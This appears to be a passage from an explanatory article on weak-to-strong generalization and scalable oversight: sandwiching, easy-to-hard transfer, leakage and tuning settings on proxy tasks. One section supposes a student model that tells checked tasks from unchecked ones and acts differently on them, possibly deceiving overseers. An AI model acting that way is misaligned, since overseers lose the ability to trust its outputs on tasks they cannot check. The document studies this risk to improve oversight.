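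Such errors do the most harm when the people who check the answers make the same mistakes as the people who supply the weak labels. Suppose the weak labels on a yes-or-no task are 70% correct, the checked answers are 90% correct, and the weak labels repeat all the checkers' mistakes. A student that copies the weak labels then agrees with the checked answers 80% of the time, and a perfect student agrees 90%. The copying student is 30 points less accurate but appears only 10 points worse, so tuning on the checked answers would favour imitation too much.

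The overseers also need weak labels for the checked tasks, and those labels should be about as unreliable as the ones for the unchecked tasks. People tend to label tasks well that they can check. If their labels are 98% correct on every proxy task, a low weight for the confidence loss will probably do best there, even if they are only 70% correct on the target. The overseers would therefore have to weaken the supervision on purpose. They could use labels from people without the relevant training, impose a time limit, or use forecasts made before the outcome was known.

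### Sandwiching experiments

Researchers already run experiments of this kind with people, called sandwiching experiments. The model's ability lies between that of a non-expert, who supervises it, and an expert, who can reliably judge the result. *Confirmation bias* (2025) credits the idea to a 2021 proposal by Cotra, with a forerunner in a 2019 paper by Irving and Askell. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) developed it into a research programme. In its first experiment, non-experts questioned a chatbot to answer two sets of hard questions. This worked imperfectly, but better than the researchers had expected.

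Weak-to-strong experiments have much the same structure as sandwiching, as Burns and colleagues acknowledge, with a small model in place of the non-expert and a dataset's correct answers in place of the expert. Sandwiching is slower and more expensive, but its weak labels contain real human mistakes. The expense is manageable when the aim is to choose settings, because the experimenter can reuse one set of human labels for every configuration. For example, 10,000 labels at a minute each would take about 167 hours per task, however many students the experimenter trained on them.

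Most sandwiching experiments keep the expert away from the supervision. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), for instance, the expert doesn't help produce the document and only judges how well it matches what the user wanted. But an expert's grades can still influence the method. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* describes an inner loop, in which non-experts repeatedly try to align the model, and an outer loop, in which researchers revise the oversight strategy and run the inner loop again. If an expert grades every round on the same task, the researchers learn which revisions raise the grade, and the final grade becomes too optimistic, as a score does after repeated testing.

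Withholding the labels of the test tasks prevents researchers from tuning the strategy to them. The researchers can use expert grades freely on other tasks while they improve the strategy. They then freeze the strategy and all its settings, and try it once on tasks for which they have seen no expert grades. They should also recruit new non-experts for the final test, since the original ones will have had practice.

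This combination comes closer to real oversight than either technique alone, but it still needs an expert for every task, so it can't include tasks that are beyond all human experts.

### Targets that are harder than the proxies

Benchmark targets usually come from the same pool as the proxies, so they are about equally hard on average. An overseer's targets are the tasks people couldn't check, so they will differ systematically from the proxies. This difference creates mismatch loss, which extra proxies of the same kind don't reduce.

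An experimenter can imitate the difference between tasks people can label and tasks they can't by choosing what to hold out by difficulty, subject or model size instead of at random. Burns and colleagues held out their largest model. In an appendix, they also studied easy-to-hard generalization, in which a model is trained on correct answers to easy questions and tested on hard ones.

The researchers got their clearest results on chess puzzles, which have difficulty ratings based on how often people solve them. They trained models only on puzzles rated below a cutoff between 800 and 1,300. The models improved on puzzles well above the cutoff, often up to a rating of 1,500 or higher. On puzzles rated 2,000 or more, they did no better than the same models without fine-tuning, and sometimes slightly worse.

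Results on language tasks were more mixed. Burns and colleagues defined a question's difficulty by the smallest model that could reliably answer it. Including harder questions in the training data generally improved accuracy, although large models trained on easy questions often did well. When GPT-4 judged the difficulty instead, training on the easiest 30% or 50% of questions worked better. Burns and colleagues warn that GPT-4's judgements may have been noisy, which would have put some hard questions in the easy group.

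Hase and colleagues were more optimistic. They measured the supervision gap recovered:

(score after easy training − score without training) / (score after hard training − score without training)

All three scores come from the same hard test. On four datasets of science, maths and general-knowledge questions, a model with 70 billion parameters usually recovered between 70% and 100% of the gap. It recovered less as the difference in difficulty grew. With ten example questions in the prompt, the model recovered 74% of the gap on college-level questions when the examples came from 8th-grade science, and 57% when they came from 3rd-grade science.

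Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, found much less generalization. They estimated difficulty from the answers of thousands of language models, using a formula from educational testing:

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

One study divided each of six datasets into ten levels of difficulty, trained a model on one level and tested it on the others. Training helped most on neighbouring levels. When the levels were far apart, the model was sometimes less accurate than before this training. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) reports a similar pattern in reinforcement learning, where models trained on easier problems failed to generalise to harder ones.

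The disagreement is partly about the meaning of "hard". Kordi and colleagues found that most human measures of difficulty, such as school grade or question length, had little correlation with difficulty for language models. They argue that questions that are hard for people may include many that are easy for a model, which would make easy-to-hard generalization look better than it is. This is a fair criticism if the aim is to learn how models generalize. But for oversight, human difficulty determines which tasks people can check, so the human measures that Hase and colleagues used are closer to the overseer's situation. Kordi and colleagues' results are a better guide to target tasks that are also hard for the student.

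The best settings depend on how human and model difficulty differ. If the target tasks are harder for people but no harder for the student, the weak labels become less accurate while the student's own beliefs stay as accurate. The best confidence weight is then probably higher on the target tasks than on the proxies. If the target tasks are harder for both, the best weight could move either way. An experiment with a small language model as supervisor may not show this effect, because questions that are hard for one language model are often hard for others.

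Each of these experiments trained a model on easy questions and checked whether it could answer hard ones, but none tested whether settings carry over from easy questions to hard ones. A learning rate chosen on easy questions could work well for hard questions even if training on the easy answers didn't help the model answer the hard questions.

An experimenter could divide every dataset into easy and hard questions, tune the confidence weight on the easy questions of the proxy datasets, and then measure the transfer loss separately on the easy and hard questions of the target datasets. The difference between the two losses would show how much the change in difficulty adds to the loss, apart from the effect of the change in subject. The weak supervisor should learn only from easy questions, since people have no correct answers to the hard ones to learn from.

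### Human mistakes and model mistakes

Burns and colleagues list two major differences between their experiments and the real problem. One, which they call imitation saliency, is that a superhuman model will probably be very good at predicting what people think, because it will have learned from huge amounts of human writing. The students in the experiments had no comparable training in predicting the mistakes of small language models. Copying the supervisor may therefore be a much greater danger in real oversight than in the experiments.

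One experiment tested an extreme case by adding the supervisor's answer to every question, in a sentence such as "I think this is correct. What do you think?", so that the student could easily copy it. Average PGR across the tasks dropped from about 0.2 to 0.002 with plain training, and from about 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss. The confidence loss still helped noticeably on several tasks, but on average it was almost useless, despite its excellent results in the ordinary experiment.

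Less extreme changes also made a difference. For each of several datasets, Burns and colleagues made six sets of weak labels with the same accuracy but different kinds of mistakes. One set contained the supervisor's real mistakes, another had mistakes on random questions, and another had mistakes on the longest questions. PGR varied enormously between the sets. When the mistakes were on the longest questions, the student learned the pattern and overfitted much sooner than with real mistakes. With random mistakes, which have no pattern to learn, the student often kept improving throughout training.

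The best stopping point can therefore change even when the accuracy of the weak labels stays the same. If an overseer matched proxy tasks to target tasks by estimated label quality, as the earlier results on label noise might suggest, the stopping point fixed on the proxies could still be far too late for the target. The proxies would also have to match the target in the kinds of mistakes people make. Labels from real people would help, and Burns and colleagues suggest using children at 3rd-grade level to supervise today's strongest models. But people's mistakes on tasks beyond all human experts might differ from a child's mistakes about school science.

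In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) studied a related problem, in which some feature of the data is more salient to a model than whether a statement is true. They tested prompts and activation probes that use no correct labels for the task, or only labels for an easier one, but did not test weak-to-strong training. To choose which layer of the model the probes would read, they found the layer that worked best for one type of probe on an unmodified set of maths problems. They then used that layer on modified versions of the problems and on other datasets, much as an overseer would use a frozen setting.

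One modification added a sentence in which a character agreed with one of two solutions, chosen at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Adding extra punctuation to one solution changed most accuracies by less than 5 points, and altering its tense changed them by less than 2. On a dataset of political statements, nearly all the methods sorted them by political leaning even when the prompt was about whether they were factually correct.

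The drop in accuracy on the modified maths problems could mean that the frozen layer was no longer the best one, or that the methods would have failed with any layer. Tuning the layer on each modified dataset would show which explanation is right. The results show that a small change to the questions can greatly reduce accuracy, and an overseer without correct answers would not notice the drop. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures could stay hidden until they caused a catastrophe.

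### Target tasks that the student may have seen before

The other major difference that Burns and colleagues list is pretraining leakage. Many of their language tasks probably appeared in the student's pretraining data in some form. Simple science questions like those in SciQ, for example, are common on the internet. But a superhuman model may have abilities that no person has demonstrated in writing, and weak labels may be less effective at drawing these out.

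Splitting public datasets into proxies and targets doesn't remove the problem of leakage, because both groups may have leaked into the student's training data. If leakage makes the student's beliefs unusually accurate on all of them, a high confidence weight could do well on both proxies and targets and still be too high for a new task. A target that is harder only for people has the opposite effect, since it would need a higher weight than the one tuned on the proxies. If both effects are present, an overseer couldn't safely correct a frozen weight by always raising it or always lowering it.

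Burns and colleagues ran one experiment without this kind of leakage. The image students supervised by AlexNet had learned to represent pictures without seeing any category labels, and they still outperformed their supervisor. Weak-to-strong generalization therefore doesn't require the student to have already seen the answers. The experiment doesn't show whether settings tuned on familiar tasks suit unfamiliar ones.

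Hase and colleagues could not rule out that their models had memorised some test answers, and they recommend tests that are private or newer than the pretraining data. For a more direct test, an experimenter could tune on old public datasets and then compare the transfer loss on old and new targets of similar difficulty.

Leakage can also distort a choice between methods. Burns and colleagues suspect that leakage helps prompting more than fine-tuning, because prompting may work especially well on text that the model already expects to see. A researcher who compared the two on public datasets might choose prompting for a task where fine-tuning would work better.

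### Training directly on the checked tasks

If overseers have correct answers to some tasks, they could train the student on those answers instead of using them only to choose settings. The student might then learn to answer truthfully in general and need no weak labels for the target tasks.

Some evidence supports this approach. Hase and colleagues found that, for college-level and high-school science questions, training on easy questions with 10% of the labels wrong gave better results on hard questions than training on hard questions with 20% wrong. Weak supervisors often have much higher error rates than these. For example, the GPT-2 supervisors used by Lang and colleagues were wrong about a third of the time.

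Canavan and colleagues trained a probe on correct answers to an extremely simple task, comparing the sizes of numbers, and used it to recognise malicious computer commands. With a 70-billion-parameter model, the probe ranked a safe sequence of commands above a malicious one 87% of the time. The methods that learned from unlabelled commands reached at most 75% when at least 99% of their training examples were safe. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the number-comparison probe reached only 67%.

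Correct labels from another subject can also be a poor substitute for labels from the target task. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) tested reward models on subjects they had not been trained on. Accuracy was 5.22 points lower when the models were trained on correct labels from a different subject than when they were trained on correct labels from the target subject. Replacing the other subject's correct labels with weak ones lowered accuracy by a further 0.23 to 2.83 points, depending on the training method, so the change of subject reduced accuracy more than the weak labels did.

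In that setting, a student trained on weak labels from the target would beat direct training if it came within 5.22 points of the ceiling. If the weak supervisor were 10 points below the ceiling, the student would need a PGR of about 0.48. With the best methods, Burns and colleagues' student models usually reached that PGR on language tasks, but not on reward modelling.

Experimenters can find out whether the weak-to-strong method beats direct training on their own tasks by including direct training on the correct proxy labels as a baseline. Both students should start from the same pretrained model, and both methods should have the same correct proxy labels. The direct method also needs tuning, which experimenters can do by holding out one proxy task at a time. A third student could train on the correct proxy labels and the weak target labels together. If the direct method performs better,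 a low transfer loss for the weak-to-strong method is of little practical interest.

The student's score before training is another useful baseline, because PGR ignores it. Suppose the supervisor scores 60%, the student scores 80% before training on the weak labels and 75% after, and the ceiling is 90%. The PGR is 0.5, which looks respectable even though training made the student worse.

### Students that distinguish checked from unchecked tasks

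A student model might distinguish tasks that people can check from those they can't, and behave differently on the two. The proxy scores would then measure only its behaviour on checkable tasks, and adding proxies or tuning the settings better would reveal nothing about its behaviour on the others.

This could happen without any intention to deceive. A student might learn to give answers that people would accept after checking them carefully. On checked tasks, those are the correct answers, so we can't use any proxy score to distinguish this student from one that has learned to answer correctly. Their answers could still differ on unchecked tasks.

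Burns and colleagues assume that pretrained models will not have long-term goals of their own and so will not try to deceive their overseers. Canavan and colleagues also exclude systems that deliberately interfere with attempts to get true answers from them. These are reasonable limits for a study of training methods, but a good result with frozen settings is not evidence that Burns and colleagues' assumption is true.

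An overseer could include some tasks that look impossible to check but have answers known to a few experts. This would catch a student that guessed which tasks could be checked from superficial signs, such as whether a question looked like a school exam, but not one that could work out which tasks the experts had answers to.

### How much a passed test is worth

A test on one random split is weak evidence, because the real tasks will differ from benchmarks in several ways at once. Burns and colleagues recommend sensitivity analysis, repeating an experiment under different assumptions to see whether its conclusions change. For frozen settings, one could measure the transfer loss separately for harder targets, new subjects, larger students, human labels and recent questions. A setting that did well in all five tests would deserve more trust than one with a slightly better average on a random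 split.

They also advise against techniques that depend on assumptions likely to fail for future systems. One example from their own work is the half-and-half threshold in the confidence loss.

A failure is usually more informative than a success. If settings don't carry over between two benchmark datasets, they are unlikely to carry over reliably to tasks that no one can check, although a poor result may also come from a flaw in the benchmark or from having too few proxies. Success on some benchmarks doesn't guarantee success on other tasks. For example, one of the methods developed by Anthropic's AI agents worked on chat and maths but failed on code.

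How large a gap the settings must work across also depends on how researchers plan to use them. Burns and colleagues hope to align a moderately superhuman model first and have it help with research on more capable ones. They suggest that the gap between supervisor and student might then be no more than about four orders of magnitude in effective computing power, which is within the seven orders of magnitude of pretraining computation that their experiments covered. Results from today's models would be a much poorer guide if researchers had to supervise a vastly superhuman system from the start.

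### What the alternatives assume about labels

If an overseer doubts that settings carry over from other tasks, the main alternatives are to obtain a few correct labels for the target task or to choose settings without any correct labels.

| Approach | Correct labels from other tasks | Correct labels from the target, before final scoring | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen transfer | Many | None | Good settings are similar across tasks |
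| Small trusted set | Not needed | A few | People can check a representative sample of the target |
| Label-free selection | None | None | Something measurable without labels reflects accuracy |

The trusted labels don't always have to be complete answers. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) estimates a system's accuracy by combining a few ordinary labels with many complementary labels, which rule out a wrong answer without giving the right one. Suppose each question has four options, and an expert rules out one of the three wrong ones at random. A system that is right 70% of the time will choose the ruled-out option on 10% of questions, so the overseer can triple that 10% to get the error rate of 30%, and from that the accuracy of 70%.

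Studies of label-free methods sometimes use correct labels for a small but important decision. The unsupervised probes in Canavan and colleagues' study can separate true statements from false ones without showing which group is which, so the researchers chose whichever assignment scored better against the correct labels. This was one yes-or-no choice per probe, but with the wrong choice, a probe that ranks statements correctly 80% of the time would do so only 20% of the time.

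An overseer could also use proxy tasks to narrow the choice to two settings, then use a few target labels to decide between them. In the two-source model, following the weak label did better on the proxies, but on the target the student was right in about three-quarters of its disagreements with the weak label. If the overseer could obtain correct answers to 25 randomly chosen questions on which the two disagreed, choosing the setting that matched most of those answers would identify the better one more than 99% of the time.
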